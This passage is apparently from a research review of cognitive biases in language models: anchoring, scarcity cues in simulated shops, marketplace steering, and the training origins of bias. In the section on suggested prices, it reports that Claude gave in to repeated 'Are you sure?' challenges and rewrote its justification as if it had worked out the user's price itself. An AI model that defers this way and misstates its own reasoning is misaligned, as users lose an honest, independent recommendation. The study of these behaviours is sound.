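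The two sides therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Lou and Sun did not test any reasoning models. They asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to reason step by step, which did not reliably reduce anchoring, but this is different from training a model to reason. The type of anchor also matters, because Lou and Sun used facts and forecasts, while many of the SynAnchors numbers were meaningless. But the type of anchor cannot explain all of the difference in results, since a seller's opening price is informative too and Takenami and colleagues still found less anchoring in reasoning models.

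The advantage of reasoning models in SynAnchors is also small. DeepSeek-R1 met the threshold for anchoring on 19 of the 60 "higher or lower" questions, compared with 22 for GPT-4o. On the slot-machine questions, DeepSeek-R1 met it on six and GPT-4o on five. The gap between these models and those with 8 billion parameters or fewer is larger. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning tended to mention the anchor more often when its answers were anchored, but these mentions could be a cause of anchoring or a sign of it.

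*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, which used a single pricing scenario, found an index of about 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5. The other models gave the same price in every run, whatever the anchor. A model might do this because it classifies the anchor as irrelevant, or because it calculates the price by a fixed rule that does not use the anchor.

### Suggested prices

An agent in a business is more likely to see a number attributed to someone than one generated at random. For *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (July 2026), Cohen and Hage-Youssef collected 350,000 recommendations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model played a pricing expert and read a detailed description of a product that cost $12 to make. The prompt then included a suggested price, attributed to an intern, a manager or a reputable consulting firm.

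When the suggestion came before the model's first answer, both models moved their recommendations towards plausible suggested prices and largely rejected implausible ones. Claude generally gave more weight to more credible sources. For GPT, the source mattered most when the suggestion matched the price it would have recommended anyway. Making the product description vaguer, or leaving out the cost and target margin, changed these results little.

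The models differed much more when the suggestion came after they had recommended a price. A single follow-up that repeated the suggested price and its source, and asked "Are you sure?", often led Claude to adopt that price almost exactly. Claude also rewrote its justification as if it had worked out the new price independently. GPT revised its answers more cautiously and continued to reject most prices that did not fit the product's economics.

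With repeated challenges, Claude also accepted many prices it had first resisted. Of the conversations where it had not given in at first, it still held out at the end in 87% when the suggested price was $10, but in only 19% when it was $160. Both prices were indefensible. Perhaps $10 was easier to reject because it was below the cost of making the product.

Claude's answers to repeated challenges also suggest that something besides anchoring affected them. When a suggested price was plausible but far from Claude's own, the answers formed two clusters, one exactly at the suggested price and the other close to the original recommendation, with few in between. In the classic account of anchoring, people start from the anchor and don't adjust far enough, which would produce many intermediate answers. The two clusters look more like a choice between deferring to the user and keeping the original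 recommendation.

The anchoring index cannot distinguish a partial shift in every answer from complete deference in some answers. Suppose a model would charge $50 on its own, and a user suggests $100. If half the answers are $50 and half are $100, the average is $75, the same as if every answer had moved halfway. The median is even less informative, because it jumps from $50 to $100 as the share of deferring answers passes 50%. The two patterns call for different responses from a company, because a partial shift makes every price somewhat wrong, while deference replaces some prices with the user's number and leaves the rest unchanged.

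### Earlier scores shown to model judges

Companies also use language models to grade other models' work, often over several rounds of revision. The record of an earlier round can then become an anchor. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* by asking eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, in 192,000 attempted evaluations. In the anchored condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a random earlier score, always below the acceptance threshold of 4.

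| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

The scores fell clearly for all eight models except Llama 3.1 8B. Model size did not predict the effect, and the changes in acceptance for the two larger Llama models were within the margin of error. The judges were not told that the earlier scores were random. A sensible human reviewer might also look harder for faults in a text that had already failed, so the drop is not necessarily irrational, but it does mean that a second score is not independent of the first.

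Some of the effect does not look like anchoring. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one creative-writing task, the average score was 5.00 with no record, 4.80 when the prompt only called the text a revision, and 4.36 with the full record. An earlier score of 1.0 lowered the result about as much as one of 3.9, so an anchoring index for this task would be close to 0 even though the full record lowered the average by 0.64 points. The record may have lowered scores mainly by signaling that the text had failed before.

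Labels can have the same effect as scores. The researchers also used GPT-4.1 to check 441 marketing messages that people had classified as compliant, drifting off topic or prohibited. An earlier model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it did not see the old label, but only 11.3% when it did. On the other 219 messages, showing it a wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

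### Remedies

Telling the model to ignore the number is the simplest remedy, but it often fails. In Lou and Sun's Ottawa question, GPT-4o's average answers still differed by 15.6 degrees after this instruction, about as much as before. The wording may have made the problem worse because it described the forecast as coming from an expert.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a warning to disregard earlier scores, and a separate instruction to judge each criterion step by step. They ran both on GPT-4.1 with one summary. The last column shows how much the score changed for each extra point in the earlier score, which is comparable to an anchoring index:

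| Prompt | Score without record | Score with record | Change | Change per point of earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

The last column shows that, with the warning, the size of the earlier score stopped mattering, but the record still lowered the new score by about as much as before. The warning worked better on the marketing messages, where accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. Step-by-step analysis made the effect worse on the summary and did not clearly help with the messages.

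Showing both anchors together appeared more promising. When GPT-4 saw both Ottawa forecasts, its average answer was 68.5°F, close to the 68°F it gave without them. But the forecasts were 60°F and 76°F, which average 68°F, so they may have cancelled out. In another question, where each anchor on its own raised GPT-4's estimate, showing both raised it from 16 to 22. The researchers compared these answers with the model's original estimates rather than with the actual outcomes, so 22 may have been more or less accurate than 16.

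Huang and colleagues tested six kinds of remedy on two small models. The most successful remedy had the model state a standard for its answer before answering. This reduced the share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 24.7% for Llama 3.1 8B but left Qwen2.5 7B at about 40%. Giving Llama useful background knowledge raised its share to 50.5%. Further training on answers given without anchors reduced the share by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

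Another idea is to average several estimates, which can improve people's judgments. Jhang tested this in November 2026 by asking models for five estimates in one response, each with a weight. With anchors labelled as random, the average index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120B. These were descriptive comparisons, not confirmed effects. The five estimates also aren't independent, because the model writes each one after seeing the earlier ones. If a model already ignores the anchor, averaging can't reduce the anchor's effect much, and asking for a range of answers may lead the model to include some near the anchor.

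When a number is known to be irrelevant, the safest approach is to remove it before the model reads the prompt, as Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend for earlier scores. This is harder with a "was" price or a manager's suggestion, which may be informative. Asking the agent for its own estimate before showing it the number would at least give the user an independent figure for comparison. The software would have to save that figure, because Claude often abandoned its own price as soon as a user challenged it.

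## Do scarcity and urgency cues move shopping agents?

Low-stock warnings have little effect on agents when products differ in price or quality. When two products are otherwise equal, a warning can decide the choice, but some models pick the low-stock product and others avoid it. There is very little evidence on urgency, because most experiments either mix deadlines with other cues or give the agent no reason to hurry.

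### How a controlled shop isolates one cue

Real shops don't put scarcity or urgency warnings on products at random. They may choose popular products or the ones they most want to clear, so we can't isolate the warning's effect from their sales figures. In a controlled shop, the experimenter avoids this problem by randomly choosing which product carries the warning.

Suppose an agent has to buy one of two coffee machines with the same price, rating and specifications, and one is labelled "only 3 left". The experimenter counterbalances which machine gets the label and which is listed first, as Halimeh's team did in the grocery experiment. If the label has no effect, the agent should choose the labelled machine in about half of the sessions. If it chooses that machine in 80% of them, the label has raised the machine's share by 30 percentage points.

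That result still would not show that scarcity was the reason, because any extra sentence might attract the agent. A stricter test puts a neutral sentence of similar length under the other machine.

Cherep and colleagues built ABxLab for their shopping experiments. The software edits each web page before the agent receives it. The agent gets two product pages as text, in separate browser tabs, and an instruction to put the best product in the cart. ABxLab either adds one of ten short messages below one product's title or adds no message. The team ran 17 models through more than 80,000 sessions, using 50 pairs of products at a time.

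In the original pairs, the two products came from the same category, with ratings within 10 percentage points and prices within 50% of each other. The team then repeated the experiment with pairs that had equal ratings, and again after editing the pages so that the prices were equal too. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Viewed first | Message | Message, equal ratings and prices |
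|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | −9.2 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | −10.0 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | −2.0 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 16.7 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 13.4 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 88.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 4.0 | 9.9 | Not tested |

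All columns except the last are for the original pairs. These models relied heavily on ratings, except for GPT-4.1 Nano, which almost always chose the product it viewed first. Messages mattered much more when ratings and prices were equal, especially for GPT-5 and o3. Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents roughly prioritize ratings first, then prices, then messages. Small price differences were often enough to settle the choice, and bigger ones added little.

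The human figures come from 30 people who made 50 choices each. Messages shifted their choices by 9.9 points, mostly because of one that named Wirecutter, a product review site. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents exceed human susceptibility on every dimension they measured, but this overstates the result for messages. On the original pairs, eight of the 17 models shifted by more than 9.9 points and nine shifted by less. People saw only those pairs, so the larger effects in the last column can't be compared with human results. People might also rely more on a message when ratings and prices don't help them choose.

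### Ten messages, two of them about scarcity

The message columns also don't isolate the effect of scarcity, because they average ten very different messages. Two cite experts, two cite popularity, two mention a drawback such as "Final sale", and two offer free shipping or a second item free. A free second item lowers the price per unit, so it isn't a nudge in the sense used so far. It had one of the largest effects, even for goods that most buyers need only one of, such as cameras and mirrors. With ratings and prices equal, it raised selection of such durable goods by an average of 49 points.

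Only two messages fall under scarcity. One describes the product as a "limited edition", which could suggest quality as well as short supply. The other says it is "available only for the next hour" and tells the reader to buy now, which makes it an urgency cue. Unlike the "only 3 left" banner, neither gives a stock level.

Cherep and colleagues chart the effect of each message but don't list the numbers. The Wirecutter message had the largest average effect in every version of the experiment, followed by the free second item and the "best seller" message. Both scarcity messages ranked lower, though all ten messages shifted choices by a statistically significant amount when ratings and prices were equal. ABxLab therefore shows that a limited edition or a one-hour deadline can influence a close choice, but the headline figures of 50 or 60 points are not estimates of the effect of scarcity messages.

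### Low stock among eight different products

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested an ordinary low-stock warning in a simulated shop called ACES. The agent saw a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and had to choose one for a typical buyer. The products were real listings in categories such as staplers, fitness watches and washing machines. Each model saw about 4,000 pages. For each page, the team shuffled the positions, changed the prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly assigned the labels "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining", with X between 1 and 5.

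They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, which gives each product a score U that adds up the contributions of its price, rating, position and labels:

P(product j) = exp(U of product j) / Σ exp(U of each product on the page)

A label that adds b to the score multiplies the product's odds by e^b. For example, the stock warning had a coefficient of −0.342 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it multiplied the odds by about 0.71. The next table applies the estimates to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The last row is calculated from the published coefficients:

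| Label added | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Only X Remaining" | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

In the last row, only Gemini's fall is clearly different from zero. The 95% intervals for the other two models still rule out a rise from 10% to much more than 11%. On the same pages, the shop's endorsement at least doubled the odds for every model, so the agents were not simply ignoring labels.

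In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Sabbah and Acar (2026) tested eight promotional devices on four models and also found inconsistent or negative effects for scarcity. Only product ratings consistently influenced the agents as they influence people. *When the Customer Is an Algorithm* (2026), an account of the study by the trade association Global Retail Alliance, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemini 2.5 Pro each made 1,000 choices in each of four product categories. The badge "Only 2 left!" had no effect on some models and a negative effect on GPT-5 in certain categories.

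According to the same account, the researchers conclude that more advanced agents may penalise overt persuasion, but the scarcity evidence for this is thin. Four models and four categories give 16 results per device, or 128 for all eight devices. If each were tested at the usual 5% level with no correction, about six would look significant by chance alone. Global Retail Alliance reports the directions of the effects but not their sizes, so GPT-5's reaction could have been a strong aversion or a slight dip.

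Differences between the cues explain the gap between these results and ABxLab's better than differences between the models do. ABxLab also tested all three ACES models, and messages raised their choice of the marked product by 30 to 37 points on the original pairs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Sabbah and Acar tested, shifted by 13 and 31 points in ABxLab. But the ABxLab averages include expert endorsements and free goods, while the other two studies report stock warnings separately. ACES also found large gains from an endorsement, so its results agree with ABxLab's where the two studies tested similar cues.

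### A tie-breaker worth about 2% of the price

Two experiments with stock warnings show that the warnings' effect depends heavily on whether the products are matched. *Nudging Our Future* (Shulman, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Brown University, tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser. Operator had to buy one of four pencils with random prices and ratings, and one pencil carried a scarcity label. Over 201 runs, the label had no detectable effect. A popularity label more than doubled the odds of purchase, and a "Buy Now" button nearly tripled them.

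Shulman then made the two best pencils equal in price and rating and put the warning on one of them. Operator chose the marked pencil in 16 of 20 runs, the same number as with the popularity label and with the button. The 95% interval is 58% to 92%, so the warning helped break the tie, but 20 runs are too few to tell whether it worked as well as the other two cues. When the marked pencil cost one cent to three dollars more than the other, only the popularity label had a significant effect.

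A much larger experiment measured how much extra an agent would pay for the marked product. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, paired products with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, added a sentence to one of them, and asked the model which it would recommend. They then raised the price of the marked product in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The increase at that point is the cue's price equivalent:

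Price equivalent = smallest price increase at which P(marked product) ≤ 50%

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product marked "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time, which looks like a very strong effect. But a price increase of 1.6% was enough to cancel it for headphones, and 1.5% for coffee machines. On a £149 coffee machine, the warning would therefore offset a price difference of little more than £2. These are the price equivalents for headphones:

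| Model | "Only a few left" | Neutral sentence | Expert recommendation | Best seller, over 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.6% | 2.0% | 19.8% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.7% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| Claude Haiku | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 9.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% or less | 0% or less | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.0% | 13.4% |
| Jev | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

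At equal prices, GPT-4o chose a product with an extra neutral, factual sentence nearly 100% of the time, and it would pay 2% more for that product. Its 95% preference for the scarce product may therefore have little to do with scarcity. ABxLab and Shulman compared a marked product with an unmarked one, so the extra text could also explain their results for tied products.

Claude Sonnet, by contrast, chose the product with the scarcity warning only 19% of the time at equal prices. It also tended to avoid a product with a neutral sentence under it, so it may have been reacting to any added text rather than to sales pressure. Testing the warning under one product against a neutral sentence under the other would help separate these explanations.

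Price equivalents should be compared across models with care, because they depend on each model's sensitivity to price as well as the strength of the cue. When two identical products differed in price by 10%, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet almost never chose the more expensive one, while GPT-4o mini chose it 35% of the time. A weak cue can therefore have a large price equivalent in a model that barely responds to price. This makes the low figures for scarcity more convincing, since the warning's price equivalent was no more than 2% even for the models least sensitive to price. Buecheler and colleagues tested only one wording, though, and "Only 1 left" might have a larger effect.

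These results are consistent with those from ACES. If a stock warning there also had the same effect as a 1.6% price cut, GPT-4.1's price sensitivity implies that the warning would raise a product's chance of selection from 10% to only 10.2%, far too small a change for the experiment to detect. This estimate is rough, because a small price difference matters far more between identical products than between different ones.

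User instructions may also affect the results, but no experiment has tested this directly for scarcity cues. The agents had slightly different goals: the "best" product in ABxLab, a good one for a typical person in ACES, and the "most optimal" pencil in Shulman's thesis. In another ABxLab experiment, with six models, adding a sentence saying that the user doesn't trust expert recommendations almost eliminated the effect of expert messages. Saying that the user is on a tight budget made price dominate the choice. Telling an agent to "ignore stock warnings" might similarly reduce their effect.

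### Position on the page

Where a product appears can matter much more than a stock warning. In ACES, all three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the leftmost column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right two. According to the fitted model, Claude would choose a product in the bottom-right corner 4.5% of the time and the same product in the middle of the top row about five times as often. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude and GPT-4.1, compared with a 17% increase for Gemini.

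These preferences can change from one model version to the next. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and its purchases shifted substantially between products. Allouah and colleagues also found that the effect of position persisted when they told an agent to ignore it and when they replaced the screenshot with a plain list of product data, so the way models process images is not the only cause.

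The effect of position varies widely between tasks. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that the average model recommended a hotel 3.7 points less often when it was listed fifth rather than first. Position barely affected most models, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. Buecheler's team found that first place was worth at most 3.2% of the price to price-sensitive models. That is much smaller than the doubling in ACES, probably because a small price difference easily decides a choice between two identical products.

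Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with field data on people. The agents inspected more products than people did. Both were less likely to inspect products further down the list, but the decline was smaller for agents. Unlike people, the agents were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list. Position affected the agents' final choices mainly at low reasoning effort.

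*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also found less position bias in most models than in people when each chose independently. ABxLab, by contrast, found an order effect of only 4 points for people and much larger effects for several models. This may be because its agents read two pages in turn instead of scanning a ranked list. The evidence suggests that rank affects agents less than people in long lists, which are closest to ordinary online shopping.

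### Steering across a whole marketplace

Real shops combine many of these devices. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in nine simulated marketplaces with eight kinds of steering that could be switched on separately. Each task had one product that met all of the user's requirements and was best on every stated preference. The steering always favoured other products, so an agent that followed it bought the wrong one. Across five model families, agents bought the right product 78.6% of the time with the steering off and 17.3% with all of it on.

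The team also switched on one kind at a time for GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort, with 60 sessions each:

| Steering switched on | Right product bought | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | |
| Sponsored placement | 63.3% | 36.7 points |
| Preferential ranking | 75.0% | 25.0 points |
| Costs revealed late | 83.3% | 16.7 points |
| Defaults and bundles | 90.0% | 10.0 points |
| Discounts and reference prices | 93.3% | 6.7 points |
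| Extra steps and obstruction | 95.0% | 5.0 points |
| Badges and prominent reviews | 96.7% | 3.3 points |
| Scarcity and popularity | 98.3% | 1.7 points |
| All eight | 51.7% | 48.3 points |

Agents shown scarcity and popularity cues together made one wrong purchase in 60. That is too few to show an effect, but the sample is also too small to rule out a true error rate of several percent. By contrast, sponsored placement had a clear effect in a separate test, which moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, the agents looked at this product in 45 of 60 sessions and never bought it. Afterward, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48.

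The combined score improved with more reasoning and larger models. With all eight kinds of steering on, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the right product 51.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. At low effort, the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, bought it 11.7% and 0% of the time. These figures provide almost no evidence about scarcity, because Sol had already resisted that cue in 59 of 60 sessions at low effort. The scores also depend on how well a model can shop, so a model might score 0% because the steering misled it or because it could not find the right product even without steering.

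More reasoning was not enough in a bigger shop with 2,112 products over 88 pages. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort bought the right product 90% of the time without steering, but never in 50 sessions with it. In all 50, it stopped on the first page, which was filled with products the marketplace preferred. When Li and colleagues made the agent write down the user's goal before browsing and check its decision before buying, its success rate rose to 80%. This remedy addresses stopping too early, which a deadline might also cause.

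### What about countdowns?

A countdown could make a product look more attractive to an agent, as a badge does, or it could make the agent stop searching and buy too soon. Existing experiments provide a little evidence about the first effect and almost none about the second.

In ABxLab, a message with a one-hour deadline made the agent more likely to choose a product when ratings and prices were equal. The message combined the deadline with an instruction to buy, so either part could have caused the effect. The agent had both product pages open from the start, was told to visit each one, and could take at most ten actions, so a deadline an hour away put no real pressure on it and could hardly shorten its search.

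Sabbah and Acar's experiment tested countdown timers separately. Global Retail Alliance reports that the timers had no stable effect, sometimes raising selection and sometimes doing nothing. This is the closest thing to a direct test of a countdown, but a timer in a product grid is just another badge unless the agent has something to gain by looking further.

CAVEAT lets agents search, and its scarcity category nominally covers urgency. But the cues the team describes adding to the shops are low stock, high demand and popularity, with no countdown. Even a large drop in this category would not have shown that time pressure affects agents.

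A better test would give agents a reason to keep looking. Each agent could start on a page with an acceptable coffee machine, with a better one several pages away and ample time to reach it. Some agents would see no deadline, some a ten-minute deadline and others a five-day deadline. If the ten-minute deadline made agents inspect fewer pages and miss the better machine, the urgency would be harmful. The offer's wording would have to stay the same apart from the time, and a command such as "Buy now!" would need to be tested separately.

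Another version could follow the 2018 experiments in which people picked a lower-paying task because it was about to expire. The agent would choose between a poor deal that ends in an hour and a better one that ends next week, and it could complete either purchase within minutes. An agent that prefers the poor deal would show the same pattern as people, though not necessarily for the same reason.

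### When the warning is true

An agent that buys immediately has little reason to care how many machines are left. Low stock might suggest that a product is popular or that the shop is clearing out an old model, but the agent will get its machine either way. Ignoring the low-stock warning in ACES or in Shulman's shop was therefore sensible, and doesn't show that the agent would handle stock levels well when they matter.

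They matter when the agent can wait. Suppose a user asks it to buy a coffee machine at some point this week. It has found a good one for £149, and there is a 25% chance that another shop will offer the same machine for £24 less. If not, the agent will come back, but if the machine has sold out by then, the next suitable one costs £40 more. With q as the chance of selling out:

Expected gain from waiting = 0.25 × £24 − 0.75 × q × £40 = £6 − £30q

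The agent should wait if q is below 20% and buy now if it is higher. A true "only 3 left" might raise q from 5% to 40%, which changes the expected result of waiting from a gain of £4.50 to a loss of £6. A real deadline works the same way, because the price will certainly go up if the agent misses it. But if the shop shows "only 3 left" on every machine all year, the message gives no information about stock, so q stays at 5% and the agent should wait.

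By design, CAVEAT includes only warnings that match the stock in its catalogue. It therefore tests whether true warnings distract agents from the right product, not whether agents can spot false ones. To test both, an experimenter could give the agent a record of past stock levels from two shops, one where products with warnings sell out and one where they never do. A good agent would buy sooner in the first shop and ignore the warnings in the second.

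## Where in training do the biases arise?

The best evidence suggests that pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, is the main influence on its overall pattern of biases. Later training can still strengthen, weaken or reverse a particular bias. Most of this evidence comes from small open models answering questions in text, not from agents.

There are four main candidates, and each makes a different prediction:

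| Possible source | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Human choices recorded in the pretraining text | Models built on the same base model share biases, whatever instructions they learn from |
| Instruction tuning | Models tuned on the same instructions share biases, whatever their base model |
| Human preference ratings | Biases change when developers train the model on ratings |
| Chance | Repeating the same training with different random numbers changes the biases |

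*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) identifies the model's architecture as another possible source of bias. In most language models, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, which may lead the model to favour items in certain positions in a list regardless of its training data.

These sources can also combine. Pretraining might create a tendency that appears only after instruction tuning has taught the model to answer questions. The base model would then look unbiased even though the tendency came from pretraining.

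### Tuned models looked more biased

In *Instructed to Bias* (2024), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues compared base models with tuned versions. One of their tests measured the certainty effect, people's tendency to give extra weight to a sure outcome. In the first version, the model chose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The second version multiplied both chances by four, so the model chose between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The $4,000 option is worth more on average in both versions, but people often switch to the $3,000 once it is certain.

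The score is the rise in the share choosing the $3,000 option. It was 0.00 for the original GPT-3, 0.24 for a version with instruction tuning and 0.67 for one also trained on human feedback. After tuning, the score went from 0.03 to 0.29 in Mistral 7B and from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5, although the T5 difference was not statistically significant. Biases were also stronger after tuning in most of the other tests.

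A low score in a base model can mean that it barely took in the question. In a test with products, the original GPT-3 almost always chose the last option. A model that did this with the gambles would score 0, because the test presents them in every order. More generally, if a share r of answers ignores the question:

Measured shift = (1 − r) × shift in the remaining answers

If three-quarters of answers ignore the question, a 40-point shift in the rest looks like a 10-point shift overall.

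*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) found that base models choose less predictably than instruction-tuned ones. The researchers fitted standard economic models of choice to the language models' answers about lotteries. The best fit predicted 69.6% of new choices by the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 93.9% for the instruction-tuned version. The base model may have been answering partly at random, or following a rule that the economic models did not capture.

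Itzhak's team also showed the base models a few unrelated questions with answers to demonstrate the format. Base Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned model's score without examples. The other base models still scored low. The 2024 study therefore left open whether tuning creates biases or brings out existing ones.

### Swapping the instructions

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the two. They used OLMo-7B and T5-11B, open models with 7 and 11 billion parameters. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5's had tuned it on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The original tuning had moved some scores in opposite directions:

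| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, tuned | T5, base | T5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Belief bias means judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is instead of by its logic. Tuning raised all three scores for T5 but only one for OLMo. It still moved the score further from zero in all six comparisons, so the bias grew stronger even where the score fell. OLMo's −0.32, for example, is a fairly strong bias in the opposite direction to people's.

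To measure the role of chance, the team tuned each model three times on its usual dataset, changing only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the training examples. They then scored each version on 32 biases, 30 of them from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. On status quo bias, OLMo scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27, so one run showed the human bias and two showed its opposite. Across all 32 biases, the standard deviation between OLMo's three runs averaged about 0.10, which is larger than many of the scores. Averaging each model's runs recovered part of the original pattern, with correlations to the scores of the developers' own tuned models of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

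Next, the team swapped the datasets, tuning OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each. This made twelve tuned models in total, and the team represented each as a vector of its 32 bias scores. Models tuned on the same dataset should have similar vectors if instruction data cause the biases, while models with the same base should have similar vectors if pretraining causes them.

The main test was the silhouette score, which measures how well a set of groups fits the data. For each model:

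Silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

Here, a is the average distance to models in the same group, and b is the average distance to models in the other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that the groups are no more distinct than chance would make them. When the team grouped models by base, the average distances were 1.18 within groups and 1.33 between them, which gives about 0.11, close to the reported 0.104. These are the reported averages:

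| Models grouped by | 32 bias scores | 6,000 scenario scores | Six outside models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| An algorithm without labels | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |

The second column of scores comes from repeating the test with a separate score for each scenario. Grouping by base model fitted the scores better in both tests, and an algorithm that divided the models into two clusters by their scenario scores grouped all but two with others that share their base model. But all the silhouette scores are close to 0, so the groups overlap heavily. Base models account for more of the pattern than instruction data do, but not for most of it.

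The last column covers versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other groups had tuned. The order of the results is the same, which is encouraging because these groups used full tuning. However, there are only ten ways to split six models into two sets of three, so this result could not have passed the team's 5% significance test.

### What the averages hide

Individual biases did not all follow the base model. These are the average scores over three runs for four of the 32:

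| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Status quo bias | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

Framing clearly followed the base model. Changing the base model moved the framing score by about 0.38 on average, while changing the instruction data moved it by about 0.04. Loss aversion followed the instruction data instead, and every run tuned on Tulu-2 scored higher than every run tuned on Flan. Loss aversion is only one of 32 biases, and picking it out after seeing the results weakens the evidence, but it shows how a bias can depend on tuning even when the overall pattern follows pretraining. Status quo bias varied too much between runs to identify its source.

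Even the framing result may depend on how the team tuned the models. To save compute, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. This lighter tuning could leave more of the base model's behaviour intact. The developers' own fully tuned versions had framing scores of 0.35 for OLMo and 0.44 for T5, so the large gap between the two base models disappeared.

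In this experiment, "pretraining" also includes differences between OLMo and T5 in architecture, size and training method as well as training text, and any of these could separate the groups. The clustering shows that the base model still affects the pattern of biases after tuning, but it cannot show that the biases existed before tuning, because it compares only tuned models.

### Does the bias come with the language?

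If models learn biases from the way people write about choices, removing the words should remove the bias. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested this with new scenarios, which made it unlikely that models had seen them in training. Each offered a certain 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point or a 25% chance of 2 points, so all three options were worth the same on average. One version described an opportunity and the other a threat. Five models, two of them with a reasoning stage, chose the certain option this often:

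| Scenario | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Naval crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Company merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Trade dispute | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

The first three scenarios show the human pattern of gambling more when facing a loss, but the career scenario reverses it. Payne argues that models have learned different habits of judgment from the language of sport, war and work. The variation is evidence against a single memorised rule about gambling on losses, but the gain and loss versions also describe different situations. With two minutes left in the championship game, the team is level in the gain version and 15 points behind in the loss version, where the coach has little to lose by gambling.

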